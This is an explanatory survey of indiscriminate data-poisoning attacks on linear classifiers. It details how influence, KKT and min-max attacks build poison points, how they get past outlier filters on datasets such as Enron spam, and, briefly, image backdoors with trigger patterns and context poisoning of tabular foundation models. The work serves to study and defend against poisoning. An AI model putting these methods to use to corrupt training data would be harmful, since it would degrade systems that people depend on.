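# Which Learning Tasks and Data Distributions Are Vulnerable to Indiscriminate Data Poisoning

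## What indiscriminate poisoning is and how its damage is measured

In indiscriminate data poisoning, an attacker adds a small number of crafted examples to a machine-learning model's training set so that the trained model makes more mistakes on inputs of every kind. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an early attack on spam filters, in which researchers wrote "spam" emails full of long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those emails learned to treat the words as signs of spam and blocked more real mail. NIST classifies such attacks as "availability" poisoning because they can make the whole system unusable. Indiscriminate poisoning differs from targeted attacks, which aim to cause errors on a few chosen inputs, and from attacks that alter the whole training set, which researchers study mainly as a way for data owners to make their data useless for training.

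The damage varies widely between learning tasks. Poisoning a few per cent of the training data can ruin a spam filter but barely affect a classifier of handwritten digits. Explaining this difference requires defining precisely what the attacker may do and what counts as damage.

### The game

The usual formal model is a game between an attacker and a victim. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, adopted it from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, and it runs like this:

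1. A clean training set of n examples comes from some distribution. Each example pairs an input x with a label y, which is +1 or −1.
2. The attacker adds at most εn further examples. All of them must lie in a feasible set C, the collection of points that the attacker may use.
3. The victim trains on everything, clean and poisoned together, by choosing the model with the lowest surrogate loss (a convenient penalty that stands in for the number of mistakes).
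4. Fresh clean examples from the original distribution show how often the trained model errs.

The attacker wants the error in step 4 to be as high as possible.

The feasible set limits which poison points the attacker can use. Steinhardt and colleagues note that a single poison point can in some cases change a model arbitrarily, so an attacker with no such limit would often win immediately. Some limits come from the data format, since a pixel value lies between 0 and 1 and a word count is a whole number. The defender can narrow the set further by discarding outliers before training, which is called data sanitisation. Suya and colleagues omit such filters when they compare datasets, to measure the vulnerability of the data alone. For convenience, researchers sometimes use a slightly larger set than is realistic. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning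 Attacks on Logistic Regression*, allow any value between 0 and 1 for medical scores that take only ten values. This can only help the attacker, so the worst case in their model is at least as bad as the real one.

The attacker in this game knows the clean data, the type of model, the loss function and the training algorithm. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) also gives the attacker the test set, and in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) the attacker knows the model's parameter values at every training iteration. Real attackers rarely know this much. Steinhardt and colleagues defend the assumption on the old principle that security should not depend on secrecy, and add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details.

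The second reason, which bears more directly on comparing datasets, is that if the best-informed attacker cannot do much harm, less-informed attackers cannot either. But a weak result from a poorly informed attacker is little evidence that the data is hard to poison. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) tested an attack that needs only the training data and flips labels. At a 3% budget, it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.01 points on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The paper's own attack, which also uses knowledge of the model and the training procedure, lowered accuracy by 1.11 points.

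### Linear classifiers, losses and margins

Most of the exact results concern linear classifiers. Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and predicts the sign of the result:

f(x) = sign(w·x + b)

The decision boundary is the set of points where w·x + b equals zero. Ideally training would minimise the number of mistakes, but that count moves in jumps and is hard to optimise, so learners minimise a surrogate loss. Two dominate this literature:

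hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

logistic loss = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

Linear support vector machines (SVMs) use the hinge loss and logistic regression uses the logistic loss, usually with a penalty on large weights. Both losses depend only on the signed score y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. At a signed score of 2, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is about 0.13. At −2, they are 3 and about 2.13. Both grow roughly linearly with the size of the score when a point is badly misclassified. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified point, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate, and an upper bound on it also bounds the error rate.

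The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance to the boundary, which is the signed score divided by the length of w. (Usage varies. Costa and colleagues use "signed margin" for the score without that division, and with the opposite sign.)

A small example shows how a poison point moves a boundary. The clean training set has twenty points on a line: ten negatives at x = −1, two positives at x = 0 and eight positives at x = 3. A linear SVM with a negligible weight penalty learns w = 2 and b = 1, which puts the boundary at x = −0.5 and gives every point zero hinge loss. The two positives at 0 have a margin of 0.5, and the eight at 3 have a margin of 3.5.

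Suppose the attacker adds one point at x = 3 with a negative label. Under the old classifier, this point has a score of 7 and a hinge loss of 8. Retraining gives w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which moves the boundary to x = 1. The poison point is still misclassified, but its loss falls to 2. The two positives at 0 are now misclassified too, with a loss of 1.5 each. The total loss is 5, compared with 8 under the old classifier, so the learner is working correctly. On fresh data with the same proportions as the clean training set, the error rises from 0 to 10%, although the attacker added just one point per twenty clean points.

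The poison point lies at the same spot as eight genuine examples, so only its label is unusual. A learner that minimized the number of mistakes would have kept the old boundary, which makes one mistake on the poisoned set, compared with three for the new one. The damage came from the surrogate loss and from the two positives that happened to lie close to the boundary.

### Counting the budget

Authors count the attacker's points in two ways, sometimes under the same letter. The budget ε is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean points. The corrupted fraction η is the adversary's share of the whole training set. When the attacker adds points,

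η = ε / (1 + ε)

With 1,000 clean examples and 30 poison points, ε is 3% and η is 30/1,030, or about 2.9%. Conversely, an η of 3% corresponds to an ε of about 3.1%. The difference hardly matters at this scale, but at ε = 30%, a budget Steinhardt and colleagues also tried, η is about 23%, and at ε = 100% it is 50%.

The two conventions also tend to differ in what the attacker can do. In the attack experiments, an unexplained "3%" usually means added points. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) instead lets the adversary replace part of the training set and defines the budget, still written ε, as a share of the whole. The learning-theory paper *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives its adversary a budget η for corrupting part of the sample. An adversary who replaces 30 of 1,000 examples also removes 30 clean ones, and so is slightly stronger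 than one who adds 30. Steinhardt and colleagues prefer the adding model because deployed systems constantly collect new data, such as reviews and user feedback, whereas changing old records would first require a break-in.

The 3% figure has no deep justification. Koh and colleagues stayed at or below it because real attackers might control only a small part of the data, and later authors kept it so that results would be comparable. The difficulty of an attack at a given percentage can also depend on the size of the training set. Lu and colleagues (in the 2022 paper) held the budget at 3% on the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens and found that two older attacks did less damage as the training set grew. Results on a subsample of a few hundred images can therefore overstate what the same percentage does to the full dataset.

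### Measuring the damage

The base error is the test error of the model trained on only clean data. The error increase is the test error after poisoning minus the base error, in percentage points. Some papers report the accuracy drop, which is the same number.

An attack is usually considered effective if it raises the error by more than the poisoning budget, so at ε = 3% the error must rise by more than 3 percentage points. At exactly 3 points, a fresh sample as large as the clean training set contains one new mistake for every poison point. Below that, the attacker uses more than one poison point per new mistake. This threshold is a convention and is not always applied strictly. For a linear SVM on Adult, a census dataset, Suya and colleagues measured an increase of 3.2 points at a 3% budget but still classed the dataset as robust.

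The absolute increase also doesn't show how high the error was before the attack. Suya and colleagues found that the best attack raised the SVM's error from 0.3% to 3.0% on the task of telling sixes from nines, and from 21.5% to 24.7% on Adult. Both increases are about 3 points, but the digit classifier now errs ten times as often, while the census classifier errs about 15% more often. For a malware detector or a spam filter, the factor of ten may be what matters, since an operator who used to handle three mistakes per thousand files now has thirty. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio to the base error might matter more in security-critical applications, and they leave it for later work.

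Adding more poison can also raise a model's loss with little change in its error. Costa and colleagues model an attacker who maximises the logistic loss on the clean training data, as a stand-in for test error. On Spambase, a spam-filtering dataset, the total loss under attack rose from about 908 at a 5% poisoning budget to 998 at 20%, while the accuracy drop stayed at 26 to 27 points. The extra poison made the model's probabilities worse without changing many of its decisions.

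Accuracy can understate the damage when one class is much larger than the other. On a dataset of colleges in which 73% of the examples belong to one class, a poisoning budget of 15% lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. But the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predictions and true labels and is 0 for uninformative predictions, fell almost to zero. The model was still right most of the time, largely because most of the examples belong to one class.

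### When every known attack fails

Finding the worst possible poison set is hard because the attacker's points affect the test error only through retraining, so the attacker has to solve an optimisation problem that contains a training problem. Koh and colleagues describe the exact problem as intractable, and published attacks only approximate it. A failed attack may therefore mean that no poison set within the budget could do much harm to the dataset, or that one exists and nobody has found it. *What Distributions are Robust to Poisoning Attacks?* (Suya, 2023) raises this doubt about separating ones from sevens, where the best known attacks with a 3% poisoning budget raise the error by less than 3 percentage points even though the victim has no defence.

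Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared poisoning with directly changing a model's parameters. Their earlier attack, with 3% poison, had changed the parameters of a convolutional digit classifier by a relative amount of 0.74 and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. Overwriting the parameters directly, with a relative change of at most 0.5, can lower the same network's accuracy by almost 25 points. Much less accurate models therefore exist at a modest distance from the clean one, but the comparison doesn't show whether any 3% of added data would make training arrive at them.

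Two kinds of evidence bear on this from opposite sides. Define the optimal attack as the one that causes the greatest test error for a given budget, feasible set and learner. Then

error under any known attack ≤ error under the optimal attack ≤ certificate

A certificate is a computed upper bound on the damage that any permitted attack can do, including attacks nobody has thought of. Steinhardt and colleagues computed approximate certificates for SVMs trained on data that has passed through an outlier filter. A successful attack proves that a dataset is vulnerable, and a low certificate proves that it is robust. A failed attack is inconclusive, and so is a high certificate, because the bound may be loose.

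The gap between the lower and upper bounds is how much more damage the optimal attack could do than the best one found, and it can be large even for logistic regression on small data. Costa and colleagues ran a solver on both bounds for an hour per run, measuring damage by total loss on the clean training data instead of error. On a breast-cancer dataset with a 5% budget, the best attack they found pushed the loss to 45.6 and the best upper bound was 73.8, so the optimal attack could cause a loss up to 62% higher. On Spambase the figures were 913 and 967, a gap of 6%. None of their 128 runs closed the gap.

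## Attack experiments across datasets

*When Can Linear Learners be Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also titled *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, contains the widest direct comparison of learning tasks. It tests four published attacks on a linear SVM and logistic regression across seven datasets, with a 3% poisoning budget for each attack and no filter on the training data. Earlier evaluations were hard to compare because some used a heavily reduced sample of handwritten ones and sevens and tested no rival attack, others allowed poison points that the data format would rule out, and others tried few datasets or models.

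### The four attacks

Each of the four attacks has its own way around the retraining problem that makes the exact optimum intractable.

The influence attack improves poison points by small steps. The attacker copies some clean examples, flips their labels, and then estimates how the test loss would change if each copy shifted slightly. For a poison point x̃ the estimate is

change in test loss per unit shift of x̃ = −g · H⁻¹ · M

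where g is the slope of the average test loss with respect to the model's weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and M measures how the shift changes the slope that x̃ itself contributes to training. The attacker moves each point in the direction that raises the test loss, returns it to the nearest permitted position if it has left the feasible set, retrains the model and repeats. Every round needs an expensive calculation with H, and the points can end up in a mediocre position that no small step improves.

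The KKT attack splits the problem in two. The attacker first picks "decoy parameters", meaning a model with a high test error that training could plausibly produce, and then looks for poison points that make this model the learner's best choice. With a convex loss, training stops where the slopes cancel, so at the decoy parameters the slopes from the clean data and from the poison must add up to zero. (The name comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which state this requirement in general form.) For an SVM the condition is

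ε₊x₊ − ε₋x₋ = g + λθ

Here x₊ and x₋ are the poison points with positive and negative labels, ε₊ and ε₋ are their shares of the budget, θ is the decoy model, g is the average gradient of the clean loss at θ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Once the attacker fixes the two shares, finding the feasible points that come closest to satisfying the equation is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

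In the min-max attack, the attacker maximises the loss on the clean and poisoned data together, rather than the test loss. The learner minimises this same combined loss. The attacker finds the feasible point on which the current model has the highest loss, adds it to the poison set, takes one training step and repeats. However, the learner may fail to fit such extreme points and keep fitting the clean data. Koh and colleagues therefore also require each poison point to have a low loss under a decoy model, which steers training towards the decoy.

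The model-targeted attack, published by Suya and colleagues in 2021 with a proof of convergence, also takes a target model as input and builds poison points that lead training towards it.

Three of the four attacks need a target model. Suya and colleagues used label-flipping heuristics to generate target models with error rates from 5% to 70%. They ran the attacks with these targets and kept the highest resulting error.

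Koh and colleagues proved that, for SVMs and logistic regression, an attacker needs only two distinct poison points, one from each class and repeated as often as necessary, to produce any model that a larger variety of points could produce. The result requires the feasible set for each class to be convex, meaning that it contains every point that lies between two of its members. Filters that search for isolated points also miss the copies because they form a tight cluster.

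### Error increases at a 3% budget

The table gives the highest error increase that any of the four attacks achieved, except in the last row. The attacks ran too slowly on IMDB for Suya and colleagues to include it in their runs, so that row comes from Koh and colleagues, who measured the increase with filters in place.

| Dataset | Task | SVM base error (%) | SVM error increase (points) | Logistic regression base error (%) | Logistic regression error increase (points) |
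|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6–9 | handwritten sixes or nines | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| MNIST 1–7 | handwritten ones or sevens | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Adult | census records | 21.5 | 3.2 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| Dogfish | photographs of dogs or fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 6.8 |
| MNIST 4–9 | handwritten fours or nines | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Enron | spam or legitimate email | 2.9 | 31.9 | 2.5 | 33.1 |
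| Filtered Enron | Enron without the 3% of points near the boundary | 0.2 | 33.1 | 0.3 | 33.0 |
| IMDB (filters in place) | positive or negative film reviews | 11.9 | 17.3 | – | – |

Suya and colleagues list a 19.1-point increase in test error for IMDB and credit it to Koh and colleagues. The best result Koh and colleagues report is a rise from 11.9% to 29.2%, or 17.3 points, and Suya and colleagues do not explain the difference. Both figures are probably too low to compare with the other rows, because the attack had to evade a filter, and an attacker without that constraint would have more freedom.

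The choice of attack mattered much less than the choice of dataset. When Suya and colleagues plotted the attacks separately on MNIST 1–7, Dogfish and Enron, the curves for any one dataset lay mostly close together. Across datasets, the increase in the SVM's error ranged from 2.4 to 33.1 points. Each poison point added more than ten mistakes on average on Enron and fewer than one on MNIST 1–7. Switching from the SVM to logistic regression changed the error increase by at most 1.2 points on any dataset, but the two learners are similar, so their agreement gives little reason to expect that the same datasets will be vulnerable with other kinds of model.

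The agreement between attacks is weaker evidence than it seems that they all came close to the best possible result, because three of the four started from target models made in the same way. If none of those models was both very bad and attainable, all three attacks would have fallen short.

Base error is a poor guide to the damage poisoning can do. The attacks add about 3 percentage points to the error on Adult, which has by far the highest base error in the table, and 33 to the error on Filtered Enron, which has the lowest. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by deleting the 3% of data points nearest the decision boundary, which a shifted boundary would reach first. The deletion cut the base error from 2.9% to 0.2%, but the poisoned error only from 34.8% to 33.3%.

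The attacks are also not optimal, at least on Enron, where several of them did worse as the budget grew. Suya and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to an optimal attack if the attacker may add points that look like clean data. With 1,000 clean examples, for instance, an attacker with 30 points can reproduce any 10-point attack by adding roughly 10 poison points and 20 ordinary-looking ones, which leaves the proportion of poison almost unchanged. Suya and colleagues say better tuning might remove the dips, but for now the 31.9 points on Enron are a lower bound on what the best attacker could do, and the most vulnerable datasets may be more vulnerable than the table shows.

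### The Dogfish figure

The Dogfish row needs a warning. Following Koh and colleagues, Suya and colleagues let the attacker see the test set. On most of their datasets this made little difference, but on Dogfish the attacks did far more damage to the test images than to the clean training images:

| Budget (%) | Approximate number of poison points | Error on clean training images (%) | Error on test images (%) |
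|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| 1.0 | 18 | 3.6 | 20.5 |
| 3.0 | 54 | 6.5 | 31.8 |

The training and test images come from the same source, so an attack that damaged the classifier in general would raise both errors by similar amounts. Here about two poison points multiply the test error by twelve while the training error stays below 1%, so the attack has overfitted the test set. Dogfish has 2,048 features per image but only 1,800 training images, which leaves many ways to change the weights that hardly affect predictions on the training images. An attacker who knows the 600 test images can choose the changes that raise the test error. On a new batch of dog and fish photographs, the error would probably be well below 31.8%.

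The test figure alone would mean an increase of 31 points and put Dogfish close to Enron. Suya and colleagues instead use a poisoned error of 8.7%, which gives the increase of 7.9 points in the table, and they class the dataset as moderately vulnerable. They say they report errors on both the training and the test data for this reason, but not how they combine them. An average weighted by the number of images would be 12.8%, so they must have used some other rule or a different poison set. One of their supplementary tables lists 8.7 as the error *increase* on Dogfish, which looks like a mistake because their conference slides give 8.7% as the poisoned error.

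Koh and colleagues obtained a similar result in a different set-up, with filters in place. Their influence attack raised the Dogfish error from about 1% to 5% with a 1% budget and to 8% with a 3% budget. Their base errors differ a little from those of Suya and colleagues (1.3% versus 0.8% on Dogfish, and 0.7% versus 1.2% on MNIST 1–7), and the two groups used different penalties on large weights for these datasets.

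### The same kind of attack against filters

The experiments of Koh and colleagues gave the defender more protection. Before training, the defender removes the 5% of points in each class that look most anomalous according to one of five filters:

- distance from the centre of the class
- distance from the class centre along the line that joins the two centres
- loss under a model trained on all the data
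- distance from a low-dimensional subspace that captures most of the data
- distance from the nearest neighbours

The attacker does not know which of the five filters the defender will use, so Koh and colleagues score each attack by the lowest test error it causes against any of them.

With a 3% budget on Enron, the influence attack raised the SVM's error from 2.9% to 18.3%, the KKT attack to 22.5% and the min-max attack to 23.7%. To reach an error of 17%, the KKT attack needed 27 seconds, the min-max attack 28 minutes and the influence attack 286 minutes, even though only the influence attack used a graphics processor. On IMDB, which has six times as many training examples as Enron and seventeen times as many features, the KKT attack raised the error to 27.8% and the min-max attack to 29.2%. The influence attack was too slow to run on IMDB and had no appreciable effect on MNIST 1–7.

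Filters weakened the attacks on Enron but did not stop them. Suya and colleagues tested the first two filters combined on the same dataset, and the best attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without a filter.

Koh and colleagues also ran the min-max attack, which works with more than two classes, on all ten MNIST digits. The error rose from 7.5% to at least 13.7%, although MNIST's ones and sevens alone are very hard to poison. The training method also differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, together with the gap between MNIST 4–9 and MNIST 6–9 in the first table, the result suggests that MNIST's vulnerability depends heavily on which digits the classifier has to tell apart.

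Overfitting of the kind seen on Dogfish does not seem to explain the damage on Enron. Koh and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on large weights, which normally reduces overfitting, and found that a stronger penalty generally raised the poisoned error unless the defender used the loss-based filter. Their explanation is that a heavily penalised model has less freedom to fit both the few poison points and the clean data, so it fits the clean data worse. Some attacks also depended heavily on knowing the defender's penalty. When the defender used a penalty ten times weaker than the attacker expected, the error under the influence attack fell below 10%, while the min-max attack still produced 22%.

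Koh and colleagues call it an open question why Enron and IMDB are so easy to attack. They guess that the two text datasets are vulnerable because they have more features and because a linear classifier separates their classes less well. Later results only partly fit this guess. IMDB has far more features than Enron, yet with filters in place its error rose by 17 points and Enron's by 21. A linear SVM classifies 99.8% of filtered Enron correctly, but the dataset is as easy to poison as the original. If separation is the explanation, it has to mean how far apart the classes lie relative to their spread, which is the idea behind the Sep and SD measurements. Another difference, not part of their guess, is that the data format sets no upper limit on word counts, while a pixel cannot exceed 1, so an attacker can use more extreme values in the text datasets.

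### Newer comparisons, including tabular data

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 add more datasets and kinds of model, but few test the same threat. The logistic-regression experiments of Costa and colleagues come closest. They found heavy damage on Spambase, a second spam dataset, which makes it less likely that the Enron result is peculiar to that dataset.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the same format. At several poisoning rates, it tests label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the labels, and backdoor attacks, which plant a trigger pattern in training images so that the model misclassifies inputs that carry it. Only label flipping is indiscriminate. It shows something about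 how sloppy or malicious labelling affects a model, but it is a poor measure of inherent vulnerability because the attacker does not choose where to put the points. Koh and colleagues tested a stronger variant, in which the attacker picks test examples, flips their labels and adds them to the training set, and found it much less effective against filters than their own attacks.

Much of the recent work on tabular data concerns tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. To classify a new row, such a model reads the user's labelled rows as context instead of training on them, so an attacker poisons the context. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested poisoning on two network-security datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. Flipping labels lowered accuracy broadly. A subtler attack used only genuine, correctly labelled rows, but chose ones close to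 the opposite class so that they crowded the boundary. This caused no systematic loss on either dataset at bias fractions of up to 20%, even on the hard rows near the boundary. That finding applies only to this way of selecting rows, as the paper notes. A different selection might do more damage.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a wider range of tabular datasets, including banknote, credit-card and electricity data. But its attacks target chosen test rows, so its results do not measure a rise in overall error.

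### Results that depended on the attack

These numbers depend on the strength of the attack as well as on the data, as the results on Enron show. With filters in place, the older form of the influence attack never raised the error on Enron above 10%. With smoothed losses, concentrated points and a better way of rounding word counts to whole numbers, it reached 21%. The older form of the min-max attack reached 10.0% on the same data, and the version with decoy parameters reached 23.7%. The older attacks alone would have made Enron look much closer to Dogfish in vulnerability.

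MNIST 1–7 is a more extreme example. Koh and colleagues ran their influence attack on it with a budget of 30%, ten times the usual, and the error rose by only 1.1 points. When they let the attack also exploit the poison's effect on the filter's estimate of the class centres, the error rose by 7.5 points. Steinhardt and colleagues had already reached 39 points at that budget with an attack built to exploit this weakness. The data and the budget were the same in all three cases, so the 2.4 points for these digits in the first table may also be partly due to the limits of the attacks.

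## The best possible attack in a simple model with two bell curves

Nobody can compute the optimal attack on a real dataset, so experiments can't show how much more damage an attack could do. Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack by hand for a simple distribution, in which two classes form bell curves on a line. Their solution shows how the separation between the classes, their spread and the room for poison points together determine the damage.

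### Defining the optimal attack

Suya and colleagues define the optimal attack for a finite training set and again for a distribution. In the finite version, the attacker faces one particular clean set, so the greatest achievable error depends on which examples happened to land in it. In the distributional version, the attacker instead picks a poison distribution μₚ on the feasible set and a ratio δ no larger than ε, and the learner picks the model h that minimises

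L(h; μ_c) + δ · L(h; μₚ)

where μ_c is the clean distribution and L is the average surrogate loss. With no sampling noise left, the problem yields to calculus.

A result about distributions is useful only if it carries over to datasets. Suya and colleagues prove that the optimal error on a finite set approaches the distributional one as the clean set grows, under three conditions:

- **Uniform convergence.** With enough examples, the average loss on the sample is within a small tolerance τ of the expected loss, for every model in the hypothesis class at once.
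- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola of curvature κ. Only one model then has the lowest loss, and any model with nearly the lowest loss has nearly the same parameters.
- **Lipschitz error.** Moving the parameters by a distance r changes the test error by at most ρ·r.

Together these imply that similar losses give similar parameters, and therefore similar errors. With high probability, the two optimal errors differ by at most 2ρ√(τ/κ). For linear classifiers with a bounded hinge loss, τ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes about sixteen times as much data. The theorem guarantees that the errors converge eventually, but gives little information about a dataset of a few thousand examples. It also requires strong convexity, which the hinge loss has only with the usual penalty on large weights.

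The earlier result that an optimal attack never does worse with a larger budget relied on the attacker being able to add points that look like clean data. A filter that wrongly rejects a few clean points can prevent this. The result still holds if the hypothesis class is convex (any mixture of two allowed models is also allowed) and, for every model, the attacker can find permitted points whose effects on training cancel out. For the hinge loss, a suitable pair of points with opposite labels cancels out in this way.

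### Two bell curves on a line

In the solvable model, each example is a single number x. Half the examples are labelled negative and come from a normal distribution with mean γ₁. The other half are labelled positive and come from a normal distribution with a larger mean γ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. The attacker may place points anywhere between −u and u, with either label. The learner minimises the hinge loss, but its weight w can only be +1 or −1, so the learner chooses between sign(x + b) and sign(−x + b) and picks b.

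On clean data the learner picks w = +1 and puts the boundary halfway between the means. Its error is

clean error = Φ((γ₁ − γ₂) / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. The attacker can hurt this classifier in two ways, by pushing the boundary away from the midpoint or by making the learner switch to w = −1, which reverses the predictions.

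### Why two locations are enough

The first case is w = +1. Examples with signed scores below 1 pull on b, positive ones upwards and negative ones downwards. Each pulls with the same force, however far away it lies, and examples with signed scores above 1 do not pull. Training settles at the value of b where the pulls cancel.

The net downward pull of the clean data is

g(b) = ½Φ((b + γ₁ + 1)/σ) − ½Φ((1 − b − γ₂)/σ)

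which is the share of clean examples that are negative and pulling, minus the share that are positive and pulling. Poison with budget ε can offset a net pull of at most ε in either direction. The attacker can therefore reach exactly those values of b for which g(b) lies between −ε and ε.

Poison at just two locations can produce every possible net pull. A share α of the poison is at −u with a positive label, and the rest is at u with a negative label. As α goes from 0 to 1, the net pull takes every value from fully downwards to fully upwards.

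Any other poison set that leads to the same b can be rearranged so that every point sits at −u with a positive label or at u with a negative label. Points that pull b upwards move to −u, points that pull it downwards move to u, and points that do not pull are split evenly between the two. The total pull and b stay the same, and no point's loss under w = +1 goes down. The attacker wants this loss to be high because it makes w = −1 look better by comparison. Under w = −1, these extreme points are correctly classified and have zero loss. Any spare budget can also be split evenly between the two locations, which leaves b in place and only makes a switch to w = −1 more likely.

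Koh and colleagues showed more generally that two distinct poison points suffice for linear learners. As Costa and colleagues point out, this result allows fractional copies of a point, so it does not by itself cover an attacker with a whole number of points and a fixed number per class. This matters when the poison set is small. The share α has the same problem, since with 30 poison points it can only change in steps of one thirtieth.

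### When the sign flips

The learner switches to w = −1 when the best it can do with w = +1 on all the data is worse than the best it can do with w = −1. Suya and colleagues call this the weight-flipping condition. For a value of b that the attacker can reach, it is

L(+1, b) + ε(1 + u) − b·g(b) ≥ L₋

L(+1, b) is the clean loss with w = +1, and L₋ is the lowest clean loss with w = −1. The terms in between are the loss on the poison, which grows in proportion to u. The left side is largest when b is as close to zero as the budget allows, so the attacker aims for that value. (The compact formula in the paper also counts b = 0 when the attacker cannot reach it. The proof does not, and the proof's version is the right one.)

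The optimal attack then has one of two outcomes. If the condition holds, the learner ends up with the clean classifier reversed, and

error = Φ((γ₂ − γ₁) / 2σ) = 1 − clean error

If it fails, the attacker can only push the boundary, and

error = ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ + 2s) / 2σ) + ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ − 2s) / 2σ)

where s is the furthest the poison can move b from its clean value. Both formulas assume that u is at least 1 and that the midpoint between the classes lies at least 1 inside the ends of the permitted range. The second assumption ensures that the poison has zero loss once the sign has flipped.

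### A worked example

The numbers below are fresh arithmetic on these formulas and do not appear in the paper. Let the means be −1 and +1, with σ = 1 and ε = 3%. By symmetry, the best b is 0 for either sign. The clean loss is 0.399 per example with w = +1 and 2.008 with w = −1, so the flip requires

0.03 × (1 + u) ≥ 2.008 − 0.399 = 1.610 (before rounding the two losses)

which gives u of about 52.7.

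With 1,000 clean examples and u = 53, the attacker adds 15 points labeled positive at −53 and 15 labeled negative at +53. Under w = +1, each poison point has a loss of 54, so the total loss is 399 + 1,620 = 2,019. Under w = −1, the poison points have zero loss and the total is 2,008, so the learner switches to w = −1 and its error rises from 15.9% to 84.1%. At u = 52, the total under w = +1 is only 1,989, so the learner keeps w = +1.

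Below the threshold, the poison can shift the boundary by only 0.075, which raises the error from 15.87% to 15.93%. The increase is small because the shift adds slightly more mistakes in one class than it removes in the other.

| Class means | Budget (%) | Clean error (%) | Worst error without a flip (%) | u needed for a flip | Error after a flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 3 | 15.87 | 15.93 | 53 | 84.13 |
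| −2 and +2 | 3 | 2.28 | 2.36 | 96 | 97.72 |
| −3 and +3 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 132 | 99.87 |
| −1 and +1 | 30 | 15.87 | 23.49 | 4.4 | 84.13 |
| −2 and +2 | 30 | 2.28 | 11.85 | 8.7 | 97.72 |

At a 3% budget, the attack does little damage until it can flip the classifier's sign, and then the damage is nearly total. Better separation between the classes raises the threshold for a flip but also makes a flip more damaging, because reversing a more accurate classifier produces more mistakes. A point at 53 would be far outside the usual range, since 1,000 clean examples would rarely include a value beyond 5. If a filter limited the attacker to u = 5, flipping the sign would take a budget of about 27%.

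Suya and colleagues remark that below the threshold, where the sign cannot flip, a larger ratio of separation to spread makes it harder to raise the error by moving the boundary. In the table, the poisoned error does fall with separation, but at a 3% budget the error increase grows from 0.07 points to 0.08 and then 0.18, before levelling off at about 0.27 as the means move further apart. When the classes are well separated, few clean points lie close enough to the boundary to resist a shift, so the poison can push it further. These differences are too small to matter here, but the poisoned error and the error increase do not always rank datasets the same way.

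### Tests on synthetic data

Suya and colleagues checked the theory on 10,000 training and 10,000 test points, with class means at −10 and 0, a 3% budget and u = 20. They varied σ and compared the predicted error, the test error under the theoretically optimal attack, and the test error under the best of the published attacks. All three fell as the ratio of separation to spread grew.

When the ratio was small, the best published attack did slightly better than the supposedly optimal one. Suya and colleagues attribute this to numerical error in inverting g. Another possible cause is that they trained ordinary SVMs with free weights and rescaled the weights afterwards, so an attack that is optimal for fixed weights need not be optimal for these models.

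The agreement is also a weaker test than it looks. Under the formulas, with these means and this budget, the sign can flip only if u is at least 160, whatever the value of σ, so the experiment at u = 20 tests only the case without a flip. Most of the predicted error is also clean error. At a ratio of 2, for example, the clean error is 15.9% and the optimal attack adds about 0.13 points.

Another experiment varied u and let the weight take any value, a case the theory does not cover. The attack put all the poison at u with a negative label. Once u was large enough, the error rose gradually with u for every distribution tested, and the attack did more damage when the ratio of separation to spread was smaller. The trained weight shrank as u grew, because an extreme poison point has a loss proportional to the weight and the learner can reduce that loss by making the weight smaller. A smaller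 weight brings the scores of the two classes closer together, so a small shift in b misclassifies more clean points.

### What changes when the weight is free

Fixing the size of the weight makes the sharp jump possible, and it also changes the threshold. Suppose the learner may choose any w and the attacker splits the poison evenly between −u and u as before. By symmetry b stays at 0. At w = 0, every example has a hinge loss of 1, and the direction in which w moves from there depends on the average of y·x. In the worked example, the clean data contributes 1 to this average and the poison contributes −εu, so the trained weight is negative whenever

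εu > 1

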